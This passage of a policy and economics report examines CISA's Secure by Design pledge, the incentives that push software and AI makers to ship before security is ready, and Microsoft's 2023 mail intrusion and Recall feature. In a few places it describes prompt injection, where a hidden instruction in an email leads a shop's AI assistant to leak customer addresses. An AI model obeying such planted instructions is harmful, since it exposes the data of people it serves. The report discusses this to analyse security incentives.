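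Even the goal on CVE records fits AI services poorly. It requires a record only for serious flaws that customers must patch or that attackers have already exploited. A company that rents out a language model repairs it on its own servers, so it could fix a serious flaw without publishing a record if attackers hadn't exploited it. Some signers have gone further than the goal requires. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services that require no action from customers.

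The number of signers grew quickly. One version of CISA's list had 183 names, and the total reached 248 in November 2024, six months into the pledge. By April 2025 it was about 300, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*.

The large AI developers Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and IBM were among the first 68 signers that CISA announced. Scale AI, which prepares training data, and HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, signed the same day. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, an undated list of 267 companies, also includes Palantir, Salesforce and Protect AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Hugging Face are not on it.

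A missing signature is weak evidence about a company's security. OpenAI and Anthropic had both contributed to the 2023 guidelines for AI, which deal with their products much more directly than the pledge does. Signing did not commit Google to any particular protection for its models, so a signature is not much evidence of AI security either. The list is more useful for showing whom the pledge attracted. Well over half of the first 68 signers sell security products or services, so they had more expertise than most software makers and a commercial reason to appear on the list. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro, itself a signer, called the participants "a very small fraction of developers in the world".

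### What the signers reported

Six months into the pledge, Jack Cable of CISA estimated in an interview with The Record (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*) that about 15 of the 248 signers, or about 6%, had published concrete reports showing measurable progress. The figure is a poor guide to the final result, because no company had reached its one-year deadline and many had signed only recently. CISA later collected reports from companies including AWS, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft and Snowflake on its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page. Neither source establishes how many signers had reported by their deadlines.

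Five large signers described their first six months in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*:

- AWS began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts in July 2024. Nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled for the first time since April.
- Microsoft began requiring it for users of its Azure, Entra and Intune cloud services in October. It also gave customers more log data, which members of Congress had criticised it for withholding.
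- Okta, which sells login systems, had finished three goals. It reported that 91% of administrators used multi-factor authentication, and set itself a target of 100% for one group of them.
- Fortinet, which sells firewalls and other security equipment, switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices.
- Sophos, another security company, considered that it had met the core requirements of all seven goals.

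Some of these changes are significant. In her 2023 speech, Easterly cited Microsoft as an example of low use of multi-factor authentication, with about a quarter of its business customers using it. Within two years, the company had made it compulsory for important services.

The numbers are harder to interpret. Without AWS's total number of customers, outsiders can't work out what share the 700,000 represent, and the count began before the pledge did. Okta's 91% has no earlier figure to compare it with. Fortinet said its change had "measurably increased" patch installation, but the article gives no measurement.

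It is also unclear how much the pledge changed companies' practices. AWS described itself as already "well aligned" with the goals when it signed. Fortinet had already met many of them, Sophos already required multi-factor authentication, and Microsoft made its changes under its own security programme. Okta provides better evidence of an effect, because it found exceptions to some of its safe defaults while preparing its commitment and decided to remove them.

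Cable claimed only that the pledge helped companies make small improvements faster than before. CISA's monthly meetings for signers may have contributed to this. About 150 people attended each meeting, where two companies usually described their work on a single goal, under rules that kept speakers anonymous outside the room. Cable thought the meetings had improved how companies handled CVE records, including those for cloud services.

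To test his claim, a researcher would have to compare signers with similar companies that did not sign. This could be done with CVE records, which are public, by counting how often each company named the weakness behind a flaw in the year before the pledge and the year after. If signers improved and the others did not, the pledge would be a likely cause, though companies that planned to improve anyway may have been more willing to sign.

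Most of the goals can't be tested this way. Cable acknowledged that no single source of data shows which products still have default passwords or whether a company has reduced a class of vulnerability, so CISA relied on what the companies published. An independent assessor would need access to a company's code, customer statistics and internal security test results. CISA states on the pledge's web page that it "does not enforce nor verify" the companies' commitments.

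### The objection that the pledge was voluntary

Critics saw this problem from the start. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* noted that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA could do little if a company worked only on the easy ones. A company could also sign for the publicity and do nothing.

When asked whether CISA would remove such companies from the list, Cable said it would probably keep them. Customers may forget a company's promise once it is off the list, but if it stays and publishes no report within a year, anyone can see that it has nothing to show. Easterly had similarly argued at the launch that buyers would see which makers had taken the steps they promised.

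The reply is partly convincing, since an agency that cannot fine a company can still embarrass it, but only if somebody notices the company's failure. A buyer would have to look up when a supplier signed, search for a report, and judge whether it addressed all seven goals. CISA's page listed the companies that had reported, so a buyer had to compare it with the list of signers to find those that had not. A company that did nothing could still tell customers that it had signed.

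To address this weakness, Cable wanted a civil-society organisation to review the signers' progress, so that CISA would not both recruit the companies and judge them. CISA also intended to publish its own progress reports and to make the pledge stricter in its second year by requiring signers to give up some of the items on its list of product security bad practices. These plans required staff who knew the companies and leaders willing to displease them, but CISA soon lost many of these people.

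### Departures and cuts after January 2025

Cable left CISA in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration and about four months before the first signers' deadline. Lord and Zabierek announced their resignations in April. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had accepted an offer to leave government, which the Trump administration made to many federal employees as part of its effort to shrink the workforce. One person familiar with the programme told the outlet that it could still succeed without Lord but that "the road will be much tougher".

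The departures were part of a wider reduction. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had promised to shrink CISA, which the administration's supporters accused of targeting conservatives in its work on online disinformation. Nextgov/FCW reported that the cuts went well beyond that work. In the same month, a leaked memo from MITRE indicated that CISA would stop funding the CVE programme. Within hours, CISA extended the contract by about 11 months. If the programme had lapsed, signers would have found it much harder to meet the pledge's goal on CVE records, and researchers would have lost one of the few public measures of progress.

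CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said that the agency's approach to secure by design would "evolve" but that its commitment to the principles remained "steadfast". She continued to urge companies to build products that were secure by design instead of passing the cost of poor design on to consumers. In that statement, she announced no successor to Lord or Zabierek and no new deadline or goal for the pledge.

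The industry had meanwhile become bolder. In March 2025 BSA, a trade association for large software companies, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not mention Secure by Design. A person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that companies would resist if CISA promoted the pledge again, and that the agency might renew it with so few resources that it would effectively close. CISA's influence had always depended on companies preferring cooperation to regulation, so they had less reason to cooperate once they no longer expected Washington to regulate them.

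### CISA's position in late 2026

CISA's new strategy confirms that secure by design has become less important to the agency. *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, a ten-page document published on 26 October 2026, is mostly about defending critical infrastructure and keeping it running during attacks. Software security remains as one objective under the first of its three headings. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) describes that objective as developing guidance and best practices. By contrast, the 2023 plan set out what software makers should publish and proposed to judge CISA's work by whether they published it.

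The strategy still places some responsibility on software makers. Nick Andersen, by then acting director, called on "vendors and technology manufacturers" to act along with infrastructure operators. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, reports that an internal memo of 2 November also lists reducing systemic vulnerabilities among CISA's aims for the 2027 fiscal year. A revived Secure by Design programme would fit that aim, but so would many other projects.

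The strategy contains little about AI. It puts CISA in charge of studying how to secure new technologies, such as quantum computing and "superintelligence", and of coordinating that work nationally (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure*). This is a large task for an agency that is still rebuilding after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Critics told Starks that budget cuts had hit many of the areas the strategy emphasises. CISA has given itself 60 days to begin reviewing whether its services can meet the new objectives, and plans to report on progress after a year.

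Other parts of the government have taken the lead on AI security. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). One of its stated purposes, protecting Americans from the cybersecurity risks of AI, is close to CISA's own mission, but CISA has had no visible part in the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) warned that the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure without CISA, which already works with them.

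CISA may be more involved than its absence from public statements suggests. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in June 2026 White House officials were considering whether CISA should use Anthropic's Mythos model to search federal networks for unknown vulnerabilities. In October CISA joined NIST and the NSA in issuing voluntary security guidance to companies that train the most advanced AI models. Using AI to find flaws in government systems would be valuable, but it is defensive work that doesn't require any manufacturer to build its products differently.

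A permanent director could change these priorities. President Trump's nominee is Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, which signed the pledge. At his Senate confirmation hearing on 19 November 2026, he gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency after two years of cuts (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). LoSapio described CISA's purpose as providing resources and information to defenders. That accurately describes most of its work, but the founders of Secure by Design had also wanted CISA to put pressure on makers.

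### The Software Safety Institute

Lord and Zabierek have continued that part of the work outside government. On 9 November 2026 they launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit that aims to measure the state of software security, change the incentives behind it, and raise the public's expectations of software makers. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) repeat the programme's argument that makers should carry the burden of security, and add that most of the flaws AI tools now find in old code belong to classes that engineers have understood for decades.

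The institute's first projects are a documentary podcast on memory errors and proposals for the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST adds details to CVE records. The proposals, written with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, would make software makers responsible for the quality of a record when they create it. The pledge had asked its signers to do this voluntarily.

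Unlike CISA, an independent organisation can name a company that broke its promise without worrying that others will leave the programme, and a new administration cannot dismiss its staff. The institute could also carry out the review of signers that Cable had planned, although Lord and Zabierek would then be assessing the results of a pledge they had helped to run. But it lacks a government's authority to convene companies, and it was still asking for donations when it launched. Like CISA, it cannot compel a company to show it anything, so it will have to rely on public evidence and on makers that choose to cooperate.

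## Why speed and revenue tend to win over security

CISA asked companies to put security ahead of features and launch dates, but a company that does so may lose money. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technology, and that companies that rush out weak products are often behaving rationally. Zabierek and Lord made the same complaint in November 2026, writing that the software industry's incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety.

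Makers tend to put speed and revenue ahead of security for four reasons. Buyers cannot see how secure a product is, and much of the harm from a breach falls on people other than the maker. Companies that enter a market early gain customers who are hard for competitors to win back. Shortcuts also save money now, even though they cost more later.

### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when only the sellers know which ones are good. Anderson retells the argument with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons are on offer. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold even though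 buyers would pay $3,000 for a car they knew was good.

In Akerlof's own model, where cars come in every quality, the result is worse because no cars are sold at all. Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars below p will sell, so the average car on sale has a quality of p/2 and is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. At prices above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is still less than the price.

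The owner of the web shop is in a similar position when she compares two AI assistants. She can see what they cost and what they do, but not how well they resist attacks. If one maker spends $1 million on security and says so, a rival that spent nothing can make the same claim. Anderson used Akerlof's model to explain why bad security products drive out good ones.

The model does not fit software exactly. The owner of a used car knows its faults, but a software maker may not know its own product's. A software maker also decides how secure to make the product, so few companies are likely to build the secure version at all. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge each seller by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group, so each seller has a reason to cut corners.

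Akerlof discussed several ways markets cope with this. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time, and a licence certifies that a doctor or lawyer has reached a certain standard. Brands work less well for security, because many attacks go unreported and a customer may never learn which product let the attacker in.

How rigorous a certification is depends on who pays for it. Under an early US scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the maker pays a commercial laboratory for the evaluation and can look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are the most likely to look bad, but the incentive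 he described exists whenever the maker pays.

### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who didn't make the decision that caused it. Anderson gives the example of fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who had almost no way to meet it. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

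The countries differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled experiment. But it suggests that how much a company spends on security matters less than whether it loses money when security fails. Anderson concluded that problems are likely whenever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

Software makers are often in the position of the British banks. Most of the people affected by the attacks on MOVEit had probably never heard of its maker, Progress Software. Large customers are harmed as well. Patrick Opet, JPMorganChase's head of information security, wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025) that incidents at the bank's suppliers over three years had forced it to cut off some of them and spend substantial resources on containing the threat.

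AI products often have a longer chain of suppliers, so the harm falls further from the companies that could prevent it. If a hidden instruction makes the shop's assistant leak addresses, the shop's customers suffer first. The shop may lose some of them, and the assistant's maker may lose the shop's business. The company that trained the language model may lose nothing, although only it can make the model more resistant to such instructions.

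An AI company has a strong reason of its own to prevent theft of its model weights, because they are among its most valuable assets. One would therefore expect it to protect them more carefully than its customers' data, but it does not bear the harm a thief causes with the stolen model.

### The value of arriving early

Anderson described three features of technology markets that reward speed. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it, as with telephones. The first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. And customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch.

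The last feature can make a customer base very valuable. Suppose moving to another assistant would cost a shop $5,000 in staff time and new connections to its order database. The maker of its current assistant can charge up to $5,000 more than an equally good rival before the shop leaves. Across 10,000 such shops, that advantage is worth up to $50 million. A rival that launches later has to overcome this advantage, however secure its product is.

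Together, these features tend to produce markets with one or two dominant companies. Anderson summarised the strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it rational in markets where the first company to grow large keeps its lead. Microsoft's history fits this account, since Bill Gates told his staff to choose security over new features in 2002, long after Windows had come to dominate its market.

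A company that wants its product to become a platform has another reason to leave security out. It needs other developers to build on the product, and strict access controls make their work harder. Anderson gave this as the reason early versions of Windows had weak protections that applications could easily bypass.

### Shortcuts and technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. As with a loan, the longer a team puts off fixing its shortcuts, the more work the fixes take. In *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014), Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google argued that AI is especially prone to this. Lai and Spring borrowed the phrase "high interest credit card" when they warned that pressure to adopt AI would lead developers to take shortcuts instead of designing for security.

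A longer paper explains why the interest is high. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, were writing mainly about maintenance, but several of the problems they describe also make security harder to add later:

- **Entanglement.** In most software, an engineer can change one part and leave the rest alone. A machine-learning model combines all its inputs, so a change to one can alter the effect of every other. The paper's phrase is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A late security fix to the model can therefore disturb behaviour that has nothing to do with security.
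- **Glue code.** The model may be only 5% of a mature system's code, while 95% moves data into and out of it. All that code fits one particular software package, so replacing an unsafe package becomes expensive.
- **Undeclared users.** If a model's output is open to everyone in a company, other teams start to rely on it without telling anyone, especially when they are short of time. Restricting access on the first day costs little, but restricting it two years later breaks their systems.
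- **Prototypes.** A team under pressure may sell what it built as an experiment.

Obsolete experimental code left in a system can also be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of such code.

The maker has to deal with much of this debt itself, but Sculley and colleagues accept that there are often sound reasons to take it on. A young company has a particularly strong reason, because if it fails to win customers this year, it will not be around to make the repairs. *Technical Debt*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning projects, describes how a rushed launch can turn out to be a lucky strategy if it brings in training data and drives a competitor out of the market. But it adds that developers often take on debt through ignorance or extreme time pressure, without weighing the consequences at all.

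### A rule for when a maker waits

A simple rule shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a maker can launch its product now or spend some months improving its security first. If it cares only about its own profit, it waits when

s × Δp × L > c + m × t

The left side is the expected reduction in harm to the maker. L is the total harm a breach would do to everyone, Δp is how much the extra work lowers the probability of a breach, and s is the maker's share of the harm. The right side is the cost of waiting, where c is the cost of the engineering, m is the profit lost per month of delay, and t is the number of months.

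The figures in this example are invented. A breach of the shop's assistant would do $200 million of harm to its maker, the shops and their customers combined. Three months of security work would cut the probability of a breach by 10 percentage points, say from 15% to 5%. The work would cost $1 million, and each month of delay would cost the maker $3 million in lost profit.

Waiting avoids an expected harm of 0.10 × $200 million, or $20 million. It costs the maker $1 million + 3 × $3 million, or $10 million. A maker that bears 20% of the harm avoids only $4 million in expected losses by waiting, so it ships early. It would wait only if it bore more than 50% of the harm.

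Lost profit is $9 million of the $10 million, so in this example even free engineering would not persuade the maker that bears 20%. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting | The maker waits if its share of the harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| One month of delay instead of three | $20 million | $4 million | 20% |
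| $6 million of profit lost per month | $20 million | $19 million | 95% |
| $50 million of total harm | $5 million | $10 million | No share is high enough |

Each of the four pressures affects a different part of the calculation. Externalities make s small, and the advantage of reaching the market early makes m large. The left side includes no extra revenue from a safer product, because buyers who cannot see security will not pay for it. The calculation also omits technical debt, as companies often do in their real decisions. If early security work saves $3 million in later repairs, the maker should subtract that from the cost of waiting.

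The rule also assumes that profits return to normal after the launch. If customers who choose a rival during those three months never come back, waiting costs much more than m × t. The rule allows only two choices, but a maker could also launch on time without automatic refunds, which might remove most of the risk at little cost.

Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose. A start-up worth $30 million can lose at most $30 million, or 15% of the harm in the example, even if a court holds it responsible for all the harm. For a small company with a dangerous product, s therefore falls as the possible harm grows.

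In practice, nobody knows Δp or L precisely. The economist Sasha Romanosky studied more than 12,000 incidents and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, so a few very expensive incidents account for much of the total. A maker that estimates L from a typical incident will set it far too low. Executives may also care about their customers for reasons other than profit, and an injury or a death is hard to value in dollars.

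### How investors and customers react to breaches

If a breach drives away investors and customers, the company bears more of the harm and has more reason to prevent it. Researchers usually test this with share prices. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without news of the breach and treat the difference from the actual movement as the breach's effect.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found an average share-price fall of about 0.89% after incidents reported between 2012 and 2022. Shares in similar companies tend to move together, and prices are more volatile around an incident, both of which can make a chance result look reliable. After correcting for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish the overall effect from zero, whereas most earlier studies had concluded that such falls were too large to be chance.

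Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The dollar figure is high because the companies were very large, as $1.9 billion is 1.3% of about $146 billion. Health-sector companies lost 5.2% on average. Maréchal and colleagues found no evidence that ransomware attacks had a significant effect.

Smaller companies' shares may fall more after an incident. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 reports filed under a 2023 US rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious incidents. Between the day before the filing and five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell by 3.07% on average. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43%. Block did not subtract the movement of the wider market and had only 24 filings from small companies, so the exact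 figures are less reliable than those of Maréchal and colleagues.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, also found that sales grew more slowly at large companies and retailers after attackers took customers' financial information. Companies responded to attacks by cutting their chief executives' bonuses. According to the later journal version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, shareholders lost much more than the attacks' direct costs, which suggests that the news changed their view of the company.

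Investors and customers therefore punish some breaches, especially those that expose personal data. But these studies measure the effects on the breached company, which may be a hospital or a shop running somebody else's flawed software. They do not measure the effects on the software's maker, and the rule above depends on the maker's losses.

The American company F5, which sells networking and security products, offers a rare look at how a maker expects a breach to affect its sales. In October 2025 it announced that hackers working for a state had spent a long time inside its development systems and had read about vulnerabilities it was still evaluating. Cybersecurity Dive reported that F5 expected some customers to delay purchases and forecast revenue growth of between 0% and 4% for the year, below what analysts had predicted. Its executives had not yet seen demand fall and thought any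 effect would fade in the second half of the financial year, according to teiss' *F5 warns breach that alarmed governments will weigh on sales*. F5 thus expected a slow year but no lasting loss of customers, which is consistent with its customers finding it expensive to switch.

A year later, F5's shares fell by about 20% in one day after the company forecast slower growth and lower profit margins, although its latest quarter had beaten Wall Street's estimates (Bishop, 2026, *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade*). One company's worst day is not comparable with an average over many incidents, but an executive who watched that fall could reasonably worry more about a disappointing forecast than about a breach.

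### Which terms are unusual in AI

AI companies probably lose more from each month of delay than most software makers do, partly because they replace their models so often. Suppose a product will earn $36 million before something better overtakes it. If that takes a year, each month of delay costs $3 million, as in the worked example. If it takes six months, each month costs $6 million, and the maker will wait only if it bears more than 95% of the harm.

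Frequent releases can also help security, because a flawed model stays in use for less time and the next version can include a fix. This works only if the company makes the fix, and a team that is always preparing the next launch may carry the same shortcuts from one version to the next.

AI companies also need a great deal of money before they earn any. They pay for computers and training in advance, often with investors' money, and those costs continue while a finished model waits for a security review. A delay could leave a company with less revenue to show investors when it next needs funds. In the rule, these pressures would raise m for any company short of cash, even if its customers were willing to wait.

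Buyers notice improvements in AI quickly, which makes Akerlof's problem worse. The shop's owner can ask two assistants the same ten questions and know within an hour which answers better, but she couldn't find out in that time whether a hidden instruction in an email would make either of them leak an address. If makers compete on what customers can test, a month spent improving answers will win more business than a month spent improving resistance to attacks.

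Other features of AI weaken the case for rushing. A company that rents a model can sometimes switch to a competitor's by changing a few lines of code, so a maker that arrives late can still win customers. Switching is harder when the company has connected an assistant to its orders, email and payments. Each answer from a model also takes costly computing time, unlike the nearly free copies in Anderson's account, so having more users does not bring the same advantage.

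### The case for shipping early

Sometimes the maker is right to ship without the extra security work. If a breach in the worked example would do only $50 million of harm, that work would cost $10 million and avoid only $5 million of expected harm. Andrew Odlyzko argued in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security* (2003) that people should think of security as "speed bumps" that slow attacks down until other protections can take over, not as ironclad protection. In Romanosky's figures, the median incident costs about as much as a typical company's annual IT security budget, so companies may already be spending a sensible amount relative to their own losses, though those losses leave out the harm to everyone else.

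Some security work is too expensive. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, supports CISA's call for memory-safe languages but told the agency that nobody could afford to rewrite all existing C and C++ code, which totals tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of lines. This is a good argument for leaving some old products as they are, but it applies less to a new AI product, whose developers can choose a safer language at the start.

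Even a huge number of friendly testers can leave most of a product's bugs for attackers to find. This limits another argument for early release, that it improves security because thousands of users and researchers find flaws that a company's own testers miss. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which a tester would come across once in a billion hours on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours of testing a year finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his assumptions.)

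Anderson thought companies could avoid this problem when one change removes many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that eliminates a whole type of memory error. A company can make that kind of change without releasing a product. Prompt injection has no such fix, so outside testing is more valuable there, but a company can get much of the benefit without exposing its customers. For example, the public competition in hijacking AI agents put no real customers' data at risk.

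Delay also costs users money, which the decision rule leaves out. Suppose 10,000 shops would each gain $200 a month from the assistant, beyond what they pay for it. A three-month delay would cost them $6 million. Adding the maker's $10 million in lost profit brings the total to $16 million, still less than the $20 million of harm avoided. If each shop would gain $400 a month, the total rises to $22 million, and an early launch is better overall, though not for the people whose data an attacker steals. The shops lose much less if they can use a rival's assistant in the meantime, and part of the maker's lost profit then goes to the rival.

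Some buyers, however, will pay for security, especially large companies. In his letter, Opet told JPMorganChase's suppliers to put security "equal to or above launching new products" and blamed fierce competition for products that reach customers without adequate protection. He wanted continuous evidence that protections work instead of annual compliance checks, and he urged other companies to refuse risky connections to their systems. One of his examples was an AI calendar service with access to a company's email, which could save staff time but would let an attacker who took it over see confidential messages.

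A bank of that size can examine a supplier's security and switch to another, so it suffers less from Akerlof's problem than a small company does. Yet even Opet complained that companies have little choice but to depend on a few leading providers. The letter shows that an important customer wanted safer products, but it doesn't show that suppliers changed their schedules in response.

F5 evidently expects more such demand. Bishop reports that the company plans to double its team of AI security sales specialists and more than double its AI security marketing. If those plans succeed, they will show that businesses are willing to pay for AI security as a separate product, whereas CISA wanted makers to include the important protections at no extra charge.

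## What AI companies have done under commercial pressure

If the economic account is right, companies will release products early when buyers cannot see a weakness and other people bear most of the harm. This is hard to test against real cases because companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a launch date. Outsiders can often establish what a company knew, what it released and what happened next, but they usually have to infer the motive. DeepSeek's open database is a poor test because nobody outside the company knows whether haste contributed to it. Microsoft is a better test because a government board investigated its security in detail and the company has since published figures on its attempt to improve.

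### The 2023 break-in at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes on Microsoft's online mail service belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations before writing the main account of the intrusion, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

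When someone logs in to the mail service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that shows who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the key can therefore forge tokens for other users without knowing their passwords. The hackers held a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When the Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when they got it.

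Several ordinary precautions would have made the stolen key useless, or nearly so. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage, and it had not finished building a system to replace them automatically. It also had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mailboxes as well. The mail service also accepted login tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google records the tokens it issues wherever it can, so a forged one has no matching record.

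The US State Department was able to discover the break-in because it had bought a more expensive licence, which included a log of access to each mailbox. British victims did not have these logs, so the NCSC had trouble checking what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Easterly had complained about the practice of selling activity logs as an extra.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". It quoted Bill Gates's 2002 memo, judged that the company had drifted from it, and advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially. The board also criticised Microsoft's handling of a likely explanation of the theft that the company published in September 2023. Microsoft soon found that it had no evidence for the explanation but left the text uncorrected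 for six months. Customers who relied on it would have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

Charging for logs was a commercial decision, and the Board documented it. It is less clear whether commercial pressure led Microsoft to stop replacing keys. Microsoft made that decision after an outage, which customers notice at once, whereas they cannot see that a key is old. This fits the argument that companies put qualities customers can see ahead of those they cannot, but the Board did not trace the decision to revenue.

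Commercial pressure alone does not easily explain why Microsoft lacked protections that the Board found at Google, Amazon and Oracle, which sold to the same kinds of customers. Google rebuilt its identity system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that targeted the company. Companies evidently have some choice about security despite market pressure, and suffering a serious attack may change what they choose.

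### Recall

Microsoft responded to the Board on 3 May with *Security above all else* (2024), which promised to put security "over all other features" and tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on it. Seventeen days later, the company announced Recall, an AI feature for a new line of Windows computers due on sale on 18 June. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Anyone who broke into the collection would have a searchable record of much of what the owner had read and written.

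Microsoft told customers that the screenshots taken by Windows Recall were encrypted and never left the computer. Outside testers soon found serious problems. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted information from an unencrypted database of screenshots, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) reported that Microsoft had kept Recall secret during development and held no public preview. Judging from outside the company, the firm also said that Recall had apparently skipped any secure-by-design review.

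Microsoft backed down in two steps, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 7 June it switched Recall off by default, required users to prove their identity before searching, and encrypted the search index. On 13 June, five days before the launch, it withdrew Recall from the new computers and offered it only to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft launches Recall to Windows 11 general availability* reports that the general release followed in April 2025, as a feature that users must turn on themselves and can remove completely.

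Microsoft announced the safer default only 18 days after announcing Recall, so engineering was probably not the obstacle. The more thorough rebuilding took until the following spring. iTnews reports that in 2026 Hagenah produced a new tool that could extract the contents of the rebuilt database. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. Few customers could judge who was right, but the dispute did not affect those who had left Recall off.

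Microsoft seems to have gained little from hurrying Recall. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reevaluating its AI efforts on Windows 11* cites unnamed sources who said in early 2026 that the company considered Recall a failure in its current form. By October, Microsoft was testing a more limited alternative, Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

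Commercial pressure plausibly influenced Recall, but this is only an inference. Directions on Microsoft (2026) described an "AI tax" that required every Microsoft product group to give money, engineers and screen space to AI features. The analysts thought Microsoft wanted to show investors that its spending on data centres would pay off. They were writing about the company in general, almost two years after Recall was announced.

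Microsoft put security first in the end because researchers had demonstrated the flaw before anyone could buy the product. Buyers usually cannot judge security, but they could easily understand a free tool that copied a person's screen history. Microsoft also bore an unusually large share of the harm because the flaw embarrassed the company weeks after its promise.

### Microsoft's overhaul and its results

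Microsoft made its May 2024 promise as part of the Secure Future Initiative, which it had begun in November 2023, before the Board reported. After the report, the company created a cybersecurity governance council and appointed 13 deputy security chiefs, each responsible for an area such as cloud services, AI or gaming, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) cites the company's estimate that the effort equaled 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 person-years, far more than went into the month of training in 2002.

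Microsoft had reached three of its SFI objectives by July 2026, nearly reached three more and made significant progress on another twelve, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The 2025 report covered 28 objectives. If that number has not changed, Microsoft had made less than significant progress on the other ten more than two and a half years into the initiative.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication covered 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. Microsoft had also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, shut down 1.4 million unused applications, and blocked 83% of its automated software build systems from fetching components from unapproved sources.

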